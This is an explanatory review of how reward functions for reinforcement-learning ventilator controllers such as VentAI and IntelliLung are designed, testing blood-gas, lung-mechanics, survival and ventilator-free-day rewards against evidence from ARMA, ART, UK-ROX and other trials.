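Researchers differ on how high to let carbon dioxide rise. In their simulation study *High PEEP in acute respiratory distress syndrome* (2016), Chikhani, Das and colleagues accepted carbon dioxide pressures from 4 to 10 kPa (30 to 75 mmHg). They based that range on early work, including a 1994 study by Hickling and colleagues that reported a low death rate with permissive hypercapnia but had no randomised control group.

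ART, a large trial of higher PEEP, was stricter. According to The Bottom Line's review of the trial, *ART*, staff raised the respiratory rate to as high as 35 breaths a minute to keep pH above 7.30. With normal bicarbonate, a pH of 7.30 corresponds to a PaCO2 of roughly 50 mmHg.

High carbon dioxide is too risky for some patients because it widens the blood vessels of the brain, which is dangerous when the pressure inside the skull is already high. *Effect of Lung Recruitment and Titrated Positive End-Expiratory Pressure (PEEP)* (Cavalcanti, Suzumura and colleagues, 2017), the report on ART, lists 129 people excluded for this kind of reason, out of 2,077 screened. A reward that scores only a normal PaCO2 would suit those 129, but it would lead the controller to ventilate many of the others faster than they need.

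### PEEP, the heart and oxygen delivery

Blood that flows past collapsed air sacs picks up no oxygen, and it lowers the overall saturation when it mixes with blood from the open lung. Reopening some of the collapsed lung with PEEP can therefore raise PaO2 and may also protect the lung. The conflict comes mainly from PEEP's other effects.

But the pressure also acts on the heart, which sits between the lungs. Higher pressure in the chest slows the return of blood from the veins, so the heart has less to pump. Stretched air sacs also squeeze the small vessels around them, so the right side of the heart has to push harder to get blood through. Both effects lower cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute.

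The organs depend on the product of the two:

Oxygen delivery = cardiac output × oxygen content of arterial blood

Nearly all the oxygen in blood is bound to haemoglobin, so its oxygen content depends much more on saturation than on PaO2. Above 90% saturation, PaO2 can rise a lot without adding much oxygen. If more PEEP raised the man's saturation from 87% to 92%, each litre of his blood would carry about 6% more oxygen. A 5.4% fall in cardiac output would cancel the gain in oxygen delivery, but his monitor would still show the higher saturation.

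Chikhani's team estimated the size of these effects with a computer model of the lungs and circulation. They fitted the model to published data to create 12 virtual ARDS patients. They then raised each patient's PEEP from 0 to 20 cmH2O in steps of 5, holding each step for ten minutes and keeping FiO2 constant. The table gives the averages. Its strain values are relative to the volume that PEEP leaves in the air sacs rather than their resting volume.

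| PEEP (cmH2O) | PaO2 (mmHg) | Saturation (%) | Cardiac output (L/min) | Oxygen delivery (mL/min) | Strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 89.2 | 6.5 | 792 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 72 | 90.2 | 6.0 | 736 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 74 | 89.5 | 5.6 | 676 | 0.56 |
| 15 | 84 | 93.1 | 5.1 | 636 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 119 | 93.1 | 4.7 | 591 | 0.43 |

Between the first row and the last, PaO2 rises by more than three quarters, but saturation rises by only four percentage points. Cardiac output falls by 28% and oxygen delivery by 25%. Oxygen delivery fell in all 12 patients. The step from 10 to 15 is close to the change the man's clinicians are considering, and over that step cardiac output in the model falls by 8% and oxygen delivery by 6%.

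Lung strain improves along with PaO2. A reward that combined a blood gas with a measure of strain would therefore favour a PEEP of 20, the setting at which the organs get the least oxygen. Balancing gas exchange against lung injury doesn't prevent harm that neither measure captures, such as reduced oxygen delivery.

The model probably overstates how uniform the effect is. Chikhani and colleagues tuned the model's heart by hand to reproduce older studies in which PEEP had lowered cardiac output, so the fall is partly built in. They also held the heart rate at 100 beats a minute, whereas a real patient's heart might speed up to compensate, and a clinician might give fluids or drugs to support the circulation.

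There is some evidence from real patients. David, Pierrakos and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate elevations in positive end expiratory pressure (PEEP)*, describe a 72-year-old with severe ARDS and severe heart failure, whose PEEP they raised in stages from 3 to 15 cmH2O. They had expected oxygen delivery to improve, but concluded that moderate increases in PEEP can reduce it. The patient's heart failure makes this an extreme case. In ART, which was randomised, 34.8% of the higher-PEEP group had low blood pressure or needed more of the drugs that raise it within an hour, compared with 28.3% of the other group. However, the higher-PEEP treatment began with a brief period of very high pressure, which may account for much of the difference.

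Chikhani and colleagues propose that lost oxygen delivery explains why high PEEP has improved survival so little in trials. The hypothesis is reasonable, but an hour-long simulation can't test it. Their virtual patients with the worst oxygenation and the most lung to reopen benefited most from PEEP, which would fit a treatment that helps some people and harms others. Staff could tell these people apart more easily at the bedside if they measured cardiac output. Chikhani and colleagues cite surveys in which few intensive care units measured it routinely, so the hospital records available for offline learning probably seldom include it.

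### More oxygen in the gas

Turning up FiO2 is the easiest way to raise saturation. It adds no pressure and doesn't slow the return of blood to the heart. It works less well as more of the lung collapses, because the extra oxygen reaches only open air sacs, where the blood is already nearly saturated.

Concentrated oxygen is also toxic because it generates reactive molecules that damage the cells lining the air sacs. PulmCCM, a critical care newsletter, considers tissue injury clear after prolonged exposure to concentrations above 70% and hypothetical below that. Raising the man's FiO2 from 0.6 to 0.8 would exceed that threshold, though a few hours of exposure is different from a week.

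Driving pressure, mechanical power and the combined index all leave out FiO2. A program penalised only on those measures would have no reason to limit oxygen, and might leave a patient on an FiO2 of 0.9 for days to keep PEEP slightly lower. If its designers penalised FiO2 heavily, it would raise PEEP instead and put the circulation at risk.

### Minutes and days

In Chikhani's model, gas exchange completed 98% of its change within about five minutes of a change in PEEP. Carbon dioxide takes longer because the body stores a lot of it, but most of the change still happens within about an hour. If a program acts hourly, as IntelliLung's does, a blood sample taken just before its next decision would therefore show the effect of almost any setting on the blood gases.

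Lung injury builds up much more slowly than blood gases change. The piglets on dangerous settings stayed on them for up to 54 hours. ART recorded air leaks over seven days and deaths over 28. If a lung tears on the seventh day, any of up to 168 hourly decisions may have contributed, and the infection that put the patient on the ventilator may have contributed more than all of them. A damaged lung exchanges gas badly, so the blood gases eventually worsen, but by then the program has already been rewarded for the good readings of the first few days.

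### Blood gases as surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that researchers measure in a trial in place of the outcome patients care about, usually because it changes sooner. A surrogate is useful only if treatments that improve it also improve survival. Correlation with survival isn't enough, because PaO2, like mechanical power, partly reflects how ill the patient is.

The standard warning comes from CAST, a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. According to Sensible Medicine's *When Surrogate Endpoints Best the Primary Endpoint*, doctors had thought it unethical to risk giving their patients a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but the patients who took them died more often than those given a placebo.

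Three large trials compared treatments that affect blood gases. In ARMA (2000), the ARDS Network assigned 861 patients to tidal volumes of 6 or 12 mL/kg. ART compared manoeuvres to reopen the lung followed by higher PEEP with a standard low-PEEP strategy in 1,010 patients. UK-ROX, reported by Martin, Gould and colleagues (2025) in *Conservative Oxygen Therapy in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adult Patients*, compared an oxygen saturation target of 90% with usual care in 16,500 people.

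| Trial and group | Oxygenation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| ARMA, 6 mL/kg | PaO2/FiO2 158 on day 1 | 31.0% before going home |
| ARMA, 12 mL/kg | PaO2/FiO2 176 on day 1 | 39.8% before going home |
| ART, higher PEEP | Higher mean PaO2/FiO2 | 55.3% at 28 days |
| ART, low PEEP | Lower mean PaO2/FiO2 | 49.3% at 28 days |
| UK-ROX, 90% target | PaO2 71.5 mmHg | 35.4% at 90 days |
| UK-ROX, usual care | PaO2 79.5 mmHg | 34.9% at 90 days |

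In ARMA, patients given large breaths had better oxygenation on the first day and needed only about 16 breaths a minute to clear their carbon dioxide, compared with 29 for those given smaller breaths. But their mortality was nearly nine percentage points higher. A program that judged the two strategies on first-day blood gases would have chosen the one with higher mortality. ARMA is the clearest evidence against using gas exchange as a surrogate, because the trial was randomised and the difference in deaths was large.

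#### ART and driving pressure

ART is the more awkward result for reward designers, because its treatment aimed to improve lung mechanics as well as oxygen. Staff first raised PEEP in steps to 45 cmH2O, plus a driving pressure of 15 cmH2O, to open collapsed lung. They then lowered PEEP from 23 cmH2O in steps of 3, measured compliance at each step, and set PEEP 2 cmH2O above the level with the best compliance. At a fixed tidal volume, compliance is highest where driving pressure is lowest, so the protocol in effect optimised driving pressure by hand.

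The intervention improved oxygenation and lowered driving pressure, although by less than 2 cmH2O at any point in the first week. If Amato's estimate from earlier trials were causal, a drop of 2 cmH2O would lower the risk of death by about 9%. Instead, the risk rose by about 20% (hazard ratio 1.20, 95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.42). Mortality was still higher in the intervention group after six months, at 65.3% compared with 59.9% in the control group.

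Driving pressure failed here too, although it moved so little that the trial is poor evidence about what a large reduction would do. The harm evidently came through mechanisms that driving pressure doesn't measure. Air leaked from the lungs of 5.6% of the higher-PEEP group in the first week, compared with 1.6% of the low-PEEP group. Cavalcanti's team suspects that overstretching and the strain on the circulation outweighed a small mechanical gain. Partway through the trial, three resuscitated cardiac arrests led the team to shorten the opening manoeuvre and lower its pressures, but the death rates before and after that change were almost identical.

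Mechanical power, as usually calculated, would probably have been higher in the treated group, as deaths were. The patients started with a PEEP of about 12 cmH2O and a minute ventilation of 8.9 L/min. At that ventilation, raising PEEP to 16.8, the treated group's average, adds 4 J/min, while lowering the driving pressure by 2 cmH2O removes less than 1 J/min. This supports keeping PEEP in the formula, but the trial also briefly raised airway pressure to 60 cmH2O, so it can't show how harmful an ordinary increase in PEEP is. The Bottom Line points out that nobody can separate the effects of the manoeuvres, the muscle-paralysing drugs given before them and the higher PEEP.

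The excess of deaths is also less certain than the headline result suggests. The Bottom Line gives the trial a fragility index of 0 because the result is already not statistically significant under a simpler test, in which comparing the two death rates directly gives a P value of about 0.06. Most of the hospitals were in South America, and death rates were high in both groups. ART may not prove that the treatment kills, but it makes a worthwhile benefit very unlikely in patients like these, even though the treatment improved oxygenation and compliance.

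*Higher PEEP improves outcomes in ARDS patients*, a systematic review with a meta-analysis, partly supports using oxygenation as a guide, but limits its conclusion to patients whose oxygenation clearly improves when PEEP is raised. That makes physiological sense, since a good response suggests there is lung to reopen, and Chikhani's virtual patients behaved the same way. However, the review's introduction says ART reduced deaths, when in fact deaths increased. ART's investigators did not test each patient's response to PEEP beforehand, so their results can't confirm the idea or rule it out. Even if the idea is right, the response would be useful for choosing whom to treat, not as a reason to maximise PaO2 in everyone.

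#### The oxygen-target trials

ARMA and ART changed oxygenation as a by-product of changing pressures and volumes. The oxygen-target trials mostly adjusted FiO2, so they come closer to testing the effect of oxygenation on its own. In UK-ROX, one group received the lowest FiO2 that would keep saturation at 90% (range 88 to 92%), and the other received usual care at clinicians' discretion. The first group received 29% less supplemental oxygen. After adjustment, mortality was 0.7 percentage points higher in the first group (confidence interval −0.7 to 2.0).

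Martin and colleagues recorded hourly saturations in about 15% of the patients. Among these, the conservative group averaged 62.6 hours in the target range of 88% to 92%, compared with 27.2 hours for usual care. With a reward of one point per hour in that range, the conservative group would have scored more than twice as high, although its survival was no better.

The two groups' average saturations were fairly close, at 93.3% and 95.1%. Their typical FiO2 was also low, at 0.31 and 0.35, so UK-ROX has little bearing on the choice between 0.6 and 0.8 in the man's case, where toxicity is a more serious possibility.

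Other trials had similar results. HOT-ICU compared PaO2 targets of 60 and 90 mmHg in 2,928 hypoxemic adults, and the lower target did not reduce deaths at 90 days, according to Healio's *Lower oxygenation target for acute hypoxemic respiratory failure does not reduce mortality* (2021). ICCN's newsletter article *The Conservative Oxygen Hypothesis Is Dead. The Lesson Isn’t* lists similar results from ICU-ROX and PILOT in ventilated patients, BOX after cardiac arrest and TRAUMOX2 after injury. Its title slightly overstates the evidence, because an average effect of zero could hide some patients who do better with less oxygen and others who do worse.

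Mega-ROX should be able to detect smaller effects. The Medical Research Institute of New Zealand, which leads the trial, has announced that enrolment reached 40,000 patients in 137 intensive care units across 14 countries. The main outcome is death in hospital, and separate sub-studies cover sepsis, brain injury and cardiac arrest. The main result does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

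The same institute helped lead LOGICAL, a trial of conservative oxygen in 1,840 unconscious patients after cardiac arrest, whose results came out in June 2026. MRINZ's *Major International Trial Clarifies Oxygen Therapy After Cardiac Arrest* reports that 38.2% of the conservative group and 39.7% of the liberal group were alive with good function six months later. It had been reasonable to expect a benefit from conservative oxygen, because animal and observational studies had linked high oxygen levels to further brain injury.

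These results matter for judging automated systems, because these systems most readily improve time in range. The University of Colorado Anschutz (2026), in *CU Anschutz-Led Trial Finds AI System Improves Oxygen Delivery in Hospital Patients*, describes SAVE-O2 AI, a trial of 300 hospital patients receiving supplemental oxygen. A device that automatically adjusted only the oxygen flow kept patients in their target range 85% of the time, compared with 63% under manual care. Staff also made fewer manual adjustments, which is useful in a busy ward. But UK-ROX gives little reason to expect that more time in range will improve survival.

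Patients care about more than survival. The same Sensible Medicine article discusses SOHO, a French trial of high-flow oxygen in 1,116 people with respiratory failure. In each group 14.6% died, but patients on high-flow oxygen felt less breathless, and 42% of them needed a breathing tube, compared with 48% on standard oxygen. The article reasonably argues that such outcomes deserve more weight than they get. Patients would choose to avoid a breathing tube for its own sake, but they have no such interest in a PaO2 of 80 instead of 72.

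### Gas exchange as a limit

A program still cannot ignore the blood gases. Severe hypoxaemia can stop the heart and damage the brain within minutes, and severe acidosis weakens the heart and makes drugs that support blood pressure less effective. Of the 290 ART patients who died in the first week, 96 had a PaO2 below 55 mmHg on pure oxygen in their last blood sample, and 124 had a pH below 7.10, though some may have had both.

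Those figures somewhat exaggerate the role of gas exchange, because blood gases often deteriorate sharply in dying patients whatever the cause. Chikhani and colleagues note that people with ARDS rarely die of respiratory failure itself and more often die of the original illness or multiple organ failure. Still, a third of the early deaths is too many to dismiss. A similar share of patients died with uncontrollable hypoxaemia in the higher-PEEP and low-PEEP groups (9.0% and 10.0%), so the better average oxygenation with higher PEEP did not clearly save the patients who most needed oxygen.

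The oxygen trials also set a lower limit on saturation for all patients. UK-ROX hospitals set alarms to sound when saturation in the conservative group fell below 88%. In LOGICAL, the default lower limit was 90% in both groups (American College of Cardiology, *LOGICAL*, 2026). These trials found that saturation makes little difference to survival within a limited range, but they did not test what happens outside it.

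This supports treating gas exchange as a limit. A program would have to keep saturation and pH above set minimums but would get no reward for raising them further, so it could choose settings within those limits that spare the lung. If the minimum pH is 7.20, the third patient's PaCO2 can go to 60. Breaths of 0.28 L at 22 a minute then give a driving pressure of 9.3 cmH2O, a power of 11.9 J/min and an index of 59. No row of the earlier table is better on any of these three measures, so most of the disagreement between them came from requiring a normal PaCO2.

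It is hard to know where to set the minimum oxygen level. LOCO2, a French trial in 205 ARDS patients, compared a PaO2 of 55 to 70 mmHg with one of 90 to 105. It stopped early, and by 90 days 44.4% of the lower group had died, compared with 30.4% of the higher group. HOT-ICU aimed for a similarly low PaO2 in a much larger and more mixed group and found no such harm. Small trials that stop early tend to overestimate effects, so HOT-ICU probably deserves more weight, but only LOCO2 was restricted to patients with ARDS, like the man.

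Pulse oximeters add to the uncertainty. According to the ICCN article, they can overestimate saturation in people with darker skin, and the error matters most between 88% and 92%. When the reading is 89%, the true value may be several points lower. A minimum reading that is safe for one patient could therefore be too low for another, unless the program allows a margin or requests a blood sample.

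A strict minimum can also push a program into the settings it was meant to avoid. If the man's saturation sticks at 87% and the minimum is 88%, a program that must always meet the minimum would keep adding PEEP or enlarging his breaths to gain one percentage point. Clinicians have other options. ART's protocol recommended turning the patient face down, giving inhaled nitric oxide, or using a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A program that can only change ventilator settings can do none of these, so it needs a rule for when to stop adjusting and call a clinician.

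## Rewarding survival and days off the ventilator

If blood gases serve only as limits, a program still needs something to maximise within them, and survival is the obvious candidate. Patients care about survival more than about any reading, and hospitals record it reliably. A reward for survival would have ranked the two groups in ARMA correctly and counted against the treatment in ART. It also doesn't require the designer to choose between driving pressure and mechanical power, or even to know how a ventilator injures a lung.

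A program learns very little from each death or survival. VentAI, an early system, rewarded survival alone and ended up recommending settings for which it had almost no evidence. The IntelliLung team instead rewarded days off the ventilator and added hourly points for physiology. This reward gives the program more to learn from, but it can score a quick death above a slow recovery.

### One result for a hundred decisions

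IntelliLung's records average about 100 hours of ventilation per patient. If the program chooses settings every hour and is rewarded only for survival, it gets one reward value for about 100 choices. The only way to tell which choices mattered is to compare patients who were in similar states but got different settings.

Such comparisons need many patients. If one setting raised mortality from 15% to 16%, a randomised trial would need about 20,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single hour at that setting must affect mortality far less than a whole course of treatment, so its effect would be even harder to detect.

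Most deaths in intensive care also have little to do with the ventilator. Halving the tidal volume in ARMA lowered mortality by about nine percentage points, a very large effect for a ventilator setting. If the smaller breaths harmed nobody, about 91 patients in 100 would have had the same outcome with either size of breath. Their outcomes depended on things like age, sepsis and pneumonia, so those outcomes are noise for a program learning about tidal volume.

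Worse, confounding by indication turns some of that noise into bias. Sicker patients get more oxygen and more PEEP, so a survival reward makes both appear to increase mortality unless the state describes the severity of illness very well.

One way to get more training signal from each death is to vary the penalty with its timing. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, a supplement to a 2024 study by Roggeveen and colleagues, sets a penalty of 300 points for a death within 72 hours, 200 for one between three and seven days, and 100 for one between seven and 28 days. Early deaths probably reflect early decisions more closely. But postponing a death from day two to day eight reduces the penalty by 200 points, whether or not the patient benefited from the extra days.

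Another way is to add smaller rewards during treatment. *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives +1 if the patient survives to 90 days and −1 if not, plus a reward at each step based on a severity score.

### VentAI

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, rewarded only survival. They took 11,943 episodes of volume-controlled ventilation from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston records that covers 2001 to 2012, and followed each for up to 72 hours in four-hour steps. Forty-four measurements described the patient at each step, and a clustering algorithm sorted these descriptions into 650 states. An action was a choice of tidal volume, PEEP and FiO2, with seven ranges for each, giving 343 possible actions. The program earned 100 points if the patient was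 alive after 90 days and lost 100 if not.

The 650 states and 343 actions make about 223,000 pairs, each needing its own Q-value. The test set has about 15 decisions per episode, and at that rate the full dataset must hold roughly 180,000 decisions, fewer than one per pair. Clinicians mostly use a few common settings, so most pairs may have had no data.

The 90-day deadline adds to the difficulty because each record stops after three days, but its final reward depends on the next 87. If a patient recovers from pneumonia and dies of a stroke on day 60, the program loses 100 points for the settings used in the first three days.

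#### The estimated return

Peine and colleagues estimate a return of 83.3 for VentAI and 51.1 for clinicians. The eICU records lack 90-day outcomes, so there they used death in hospital instead and estimated a return of 84.1 for VentAI. They compared a low estimate for VentAI with a high one for the clinicians, which sounds cautious.

The clinicians' return of 51.1 is strangely low, though. With rewards of plus and minus 100 and little discounting, it corresponds to a mortality of about 24%, but only 15.8% of the patients died within 90 days, which would give a return of about 68. Peine and colleagues warn against reading exact death rates off the return, but the gap is too large to ignore. In their own results, VentAI's best policy beat the estimate for clinicians by 42.6 points and the observed care by only 22.6, so almost half of the advantage depends on how the team estimated the clinicians'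 return.

No patient received VentAI's settings. The team estimated its return with weighted importance sampling, which reuses the recorded outcomes and gives more weight to patients whose clinicians acted as VentAI would have. Close matches over a whole episode are rare. If clinicians agreed with VentAI on half of their decisions, all 15 decisions in an episode would match for about one patient in 33,000, and the test set has 2,443 episodes. Evaluators can relax the matching, but the estimate still depends on a small number of patients.

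#### The choice of breath size

VentAI's choices are more informative than its score. Peine's team published how many more or fewer times VentAI chose each range of tidal volume than the clinicians did, over 36,225 decisions in the test set. They also gave most of these differences as percentages, so readers can calculate the approximate counts.

| Tidal volume (mL/kg) | Change (published) | Clinicians (implied) | VentAI (implied) |
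|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2.5 | +218 | 650 | 870 |
| 2.5–5 | +2,406 | 47 | 2,453 |
| 5–7.5 | +12,504 | 6,160 | 18,670 |
| 7.5–10 | −11,415 | 22,470 | 11,060 |
| 10–12.5 | −3,006 | 6,070 | 3,070 |
| 12.5–15 | −576 | 690 | 110 |
| Over 15 | −131 | 131 | 0 |

The biggest change is from breaths of 7.5–10 mL/kg to breaths of 5–7.5 mL/kg. This agrees with ARMA, even though VentAI's reward included nothing for small breaths. It is the best evidence in the study that a survival reward can capture a real treatment effect.

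The row for 2.5–5 mL/kg is much less reassuring. VentAI chose breaths of this size 2,406 more times than clinicians did, and the published increase appears to be 5,119.1%. That means clinicians chose them 47 times, or about once in 770 decisions, while VentAI chose them about once in 15. The training data had three times as many episodes and probably held about 140 such decisions, spread over as many as 650 states. VentAI used ordinary Q-learning, without the penalty on rare actions that later systems adopted, so a few patients who happened to survive could have given these breaths a high value.

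The ultra-low tidal volume trials used breaths of 4 mL/kg, but clinicians who go that low usually raise the rate or remove carbon dioxide by other means. The main version of VentAI doesn't set the rate. The third example patient from the previous section has a PaCO2 of 40 mmHg with breaths of 6 mL/kg at 16 a minute. At the same rate, breaths of 4 mL/kg would raise it to 83 mmHg.

Most entries in the lowest range are probably recording errors. For someone with a predicted weight of 70 kg, 2.5 mL/kg is 175 mL, which is less than the 200 mL of dead space in the man with the falling saturation, so almost none of each breath would reach the blood. Clinicians are unlikely to have deliberately chosen such breaths 650 times and the next range up only 47 times. If those patients lived, a survival reward credits the error as though it were a treatment. VentAI chose this range more often than it appears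 in the records.

#### What VentAI could not see

Peine and colleagues list lung pressures among the measurements that might improve VentAI if added later. VentAI therefore chose tidal volumes without information on the driving pressure they would produce. A patient with very stiff lungs could easily fall into the same state as one with much less stiff lungs.

Prothrombin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots, was the second most influential variable in VentAI's choices. Peine's team connect this with the clotting problems that accompany lung injury and sepsis. A simpler explanation is that abnormal clotting predicts death, so a program rewarded for survival would rely on it, even though it is a poor guide to how large a breath a patient's lungs can take.

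Confounding may also explain why VentAI favored moderate oxygen. It chose an FiO2 above 55% about 60% less often than clinicians did, and chose 50 to 55% much more often. Avoiding unnecessary oxygen is sensible, but because the sickest patients get the most oxygen, a program could learn to avoid high levels even from records in which they did no harm.

#### Two patients who died

To illustrate the system, Peine and colleagues describe a 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old man with fluid around his lungs. Both died within 90 days, so the care each received scored −100, while VentAI's settings scored +96 and +98.

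The two kinds of score are not comparable, because the −100 records what happened to a patient and the +96 is a prediction about settings that nobody tried on him. Taken at face value, +96 means a 98% chance of survival and +98 means 99%, in a population where about one patient in six died. Different ventilation might have saved one of these men, but it is not believable that it would have made death almost impossible for an 82-year-old in intensive care. More likely, VentAI overestimated the benefit of its own actions.

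VentAI changed the older man's settings 25 times in three days, compared with 5 changes by his clinicians. The paper treats the frequent changes as a strength, but they could equally come from small errors in Q-values that lie close together.

Peine and colleagues suggest that a more specific reward, such as one based on the risk of ventilator-induced lung injury, might tie the settings more directly to the outcome. They also point out that the clinicians in their data practised before small breaths became routine, so VentAI would probably improve less on the decisions of doctors today.

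### Counting ventilator-free days

Clinical trials face a milder version of the same problem, because deaths are too few and too dependent on the underlying disease to show the effect of most treatments. Many trials of ventilation therefore count ventilator-free days. Schoenfeld and Bernard set out the statistics of the measure in 2002 for the ARDS Network, the group that ran ARMA. In its usual form:

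Ventilator-free days = 28 − days on the ventilator, for a patient alive at day 28

Ventilator-free days = 0, for a patient who dies before then or is still on the ventilator

A patient who comes off the ventilator after ten days and lives scores 18, while one who comes off after five days but dies on day 20 scores 0.

Ventilator-free days have an advantage over survival as a reward because they distinguish between survivors, which lets the program learn something from each one. VentAI gave the same 100 points to a patient who needed the ventilator for two days and one who needed it for 25, though the second had a far worse time and a higher risk of infection and muscle wasting. The settings can also influence time on the ventilator more directly than survival, although sedation and staffing affect it too.

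Trials that use this measure also need fewer patients. Critical Care Reviews notes that PReVENT, a trial of tidal volume, planned to enrol 952 patients to detect a difference of one day. The calculation used a standard deviation of five days, which is optimistic for sick patients. If 16% of a group die and score 0 while everyone else scores 24, the standard deviation is almost nine days, and the trial would need about three times as many patients. That is still far fewer than the 40,000 needed to detect a one-point difference in mortality.

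The main objection to ventilator-free days is that they combine survival and time on the ventilator, which differ greatly in importance. *Reappraisal of ventilator-free days in critical care research* (2019) argues that combining them makes the result hard to understand and leads to imprecise interpretations. If a treatment shortened survivors' ventilation from 12 days to 10 but raised mortality from 30% to 33%, the average number of ventilator-free days would rise from 11.2 to 12.1. A program that maximised the average would adopt the treatment, even though three more patients in every hundred would die.

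Anyone who uses average ventilator-free days is weighing deaths against days on the ventilator, usually without stating the weights. When survivors average 16 ventilator-free days, one death counts the same as keeping 16 other patients on the ventilator for a day longer. Few clinicians or patients would agree to that. *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care* (2025), which isn't specific to ventilation, at least makes the weighting explicit, with a standard reward that is half mortality and half length of stay.

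*Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* compared several ways to analyse ventilator-free days in 3,000 simulated trials with 300 patients per group, and found that comparing medians did poorly at detecting real effects. In an accompanying editorial, Bruhn, Kattan and Cavalcanti (2024) list methods that do better, provided the treatment shortens ventilation and doesn't increase mortality. One of them, the win ratio, compares patients in pairs, first on survival and then, if survival doesn't settle it, on time on the ventilator. This avoids an arbitrary weighting of death against days on the ventilator, but it ranks patients, whereas a learning program needs a number for each one.

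### IntelliLung's reward

Yousuf and colleagues chose ventilator-free days for IntelliLung because they consider mortality a poor guide to the quality of ventilation. Their 2025 preprint adds up three terms at every hourly step:

Reward = range reward − 1 + w × (ventilator-free days ÷ 30)

The range reward is the weighted share of seven measurements that lie within safe limits, so it runs from 0 to 1. The −1 is a time penalty meant to stop the program from prolonging ventilation to collect more range reward. The last term uses the patient's final number of ventilator-free days, weighted by w.

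| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| PaO2 | 55–80 mmHg | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, blood sample | 88–96% | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation, finger probe | 88–96% | 2 |
| PaCO2 | 28–55 mmHg | 2 |
| pH | 7.30–7.45 | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 60–109 mmHg | 1 |
| Heart rate | 70–109 beats/min | 1 |

The ranges themselves are sensible. They allow moderately high carbon dioxide and offer no further reward once PaO2 passes 80, so the program gains nothing by aiming for normal values.

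The weights are harder to defend. Three of the seven measurements describe the oxygen in the blood, and two of those measure the same quantity in different ways. The three carry half the total weight, and adding PaCO2 and pH brings the share for gas exchange to ten twelfths. No term covers driving pressure, plateau pressure, tidal volume or mechanical power, so breaths of 6 and 12 mL/kg earn the same range reward if the blood gases match. Lung injury affects the score only if it later prolongs ventilation or kills the patient.

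For the man with a saturation of 87%, all three oxygen measurements are probably out of range, since that saturation usually means a PaO2 a little under 55. Bringing all three into range would earn half a point an hour. Each measurement gets full credit inside its range and none outside it, so the program would get no credit for raising a saturation from 70% to 87%, but half a point for raising it from 87% to 88%.

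#### Sharing the credit evenly

A designer could reward ventilator-free days once, at the end. Yousuf and colleagues tried this and found the result very sensitive to w, the weight on that reward. When the weight was large, the hourly range reward had no influence on the program, and when it was small, discounting left almost none of the final reward for the early decisions.

Their solution was to include the term in the reward at every step. Each hour of a patient's stay then receives the same credit for the final result, so early hours no longer receive less. But this doesn't identify which hours helped. If a patient gets dangerously large breaths for one night and recovers anyway, each hour of that night receives as much credit as any other hour of his stay. With enough patients the differences may average out, as they may with a survival reward.

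#### Results

All three of the team's algorithms had a higher estimated return than the clinicians, who scored −8.83. Implicit Q-learning reached −6.90, conservative Q-learning −5.42 and EDAC −3.02. For a patient who spends 100 hours on the ventilator, keeping one of the oxygen measurements in range for 18 more of those hours would raise the return by as much as the gap between the clinicians and implicit Q-learning. The return alone can't show whether the higher estimates came from better blood gases, shorter ventilation or errors in the estimate.

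The team also checked whether the Q-values reflected their aims by calculating the rank correlation between each patient's average Q-value and average range reward. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.37 when the reward combined ventilator-free days with safe ranges, 0.04 when it combined a mortality reward of plus or minus 100 with the same safe ranges, and −0.04 when it used mortality alone.

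Yousuf and colleagues conclude that their reward captures both clinical aims better. Their result shows that the mortality reward outweighed the hourly physiology, but this was bound to happen when one term was worth 100 points and the other at most one point an hour. A smaller mortality reward might have done better. A program trained on points for safe ranges should also assign higher values to patients within those ranges, so 0.37 is evidence that the training worked but does not show that patients would benefit.

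The correlation with time on the ventilator matters more, because shortening ventilation was the team's primary aim. It was −0.33 under the new reward, −0.31 under mortality alone and −0.33 under mortality plus ranges. By this measure, replacing mortality with ventilator-free days made practically no difference. The measure is also flawed, because a patient who dies on the second day also spends little time on the ventilator.

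#### The conference version

Yousuf, Li and colleagues chose the reward more carefully in the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2026, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions*. They report in the abstract that they selected it by multi-objective optimisation and that this treated the clinical aims more evenly.

According to Paper Notes' automated summary of the full paper, *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions*, the team measured how well each candidate reward's Q-values correlated with ventilator-free days and with the range reward. They chose the reward whose larger shortfall from the best achievable correlations was smallest. It gave credit for ventilator-free days at every step, with w set to 0.5. This raised the correlation with ventilator-free days from 0.48 to 0.56 and kept the correlation with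 the range reward high. Ventilator-free days are a better test than time on the ventilator because they don't make early deaths look like successes.

The definition of ventilator-free days also changed. The preprint credited patients who died after coming off the ventilator with the days they survived off it, to distinguish them from those who died on it. According to Paper Notes, the conference version gives zero to everyone who dies, as most trials do. The time penalty is still −1. The optimisation could balance only the aims the team chose, and the seven measurements still include nothing about pressure or volume.

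### Scoring five patients with the formula

A designer can check a reward function before any training by writing down a few patients' courses, ranking them, and calculating the return for each. Yousuf and colleagues don't report such a check, but their formula makes it easy. The table uses their discount factor of 0.99 per hour and a w of 0.5. It assumes that the weighted share of measurements in range stays constant at 60% or 80%.

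| Patient's course | Ventilator-free days (of 30) | Return, 60% in range | Return, 80% in range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off the ventilator after 1 day, lives | 29 | 1.8 | 6.1 |
| Off after 6 days, lives | 24 | 0.0 | 15.3 |
| Off after 20 days, lives | 10 | −23.1 | −3.3 |
| Still on the ventilator at 30 days, lives | 0 | −40.0 | −20.0 |
| Dies on the ventilator after 2 days | 0 | −15.3 | −7.7 |

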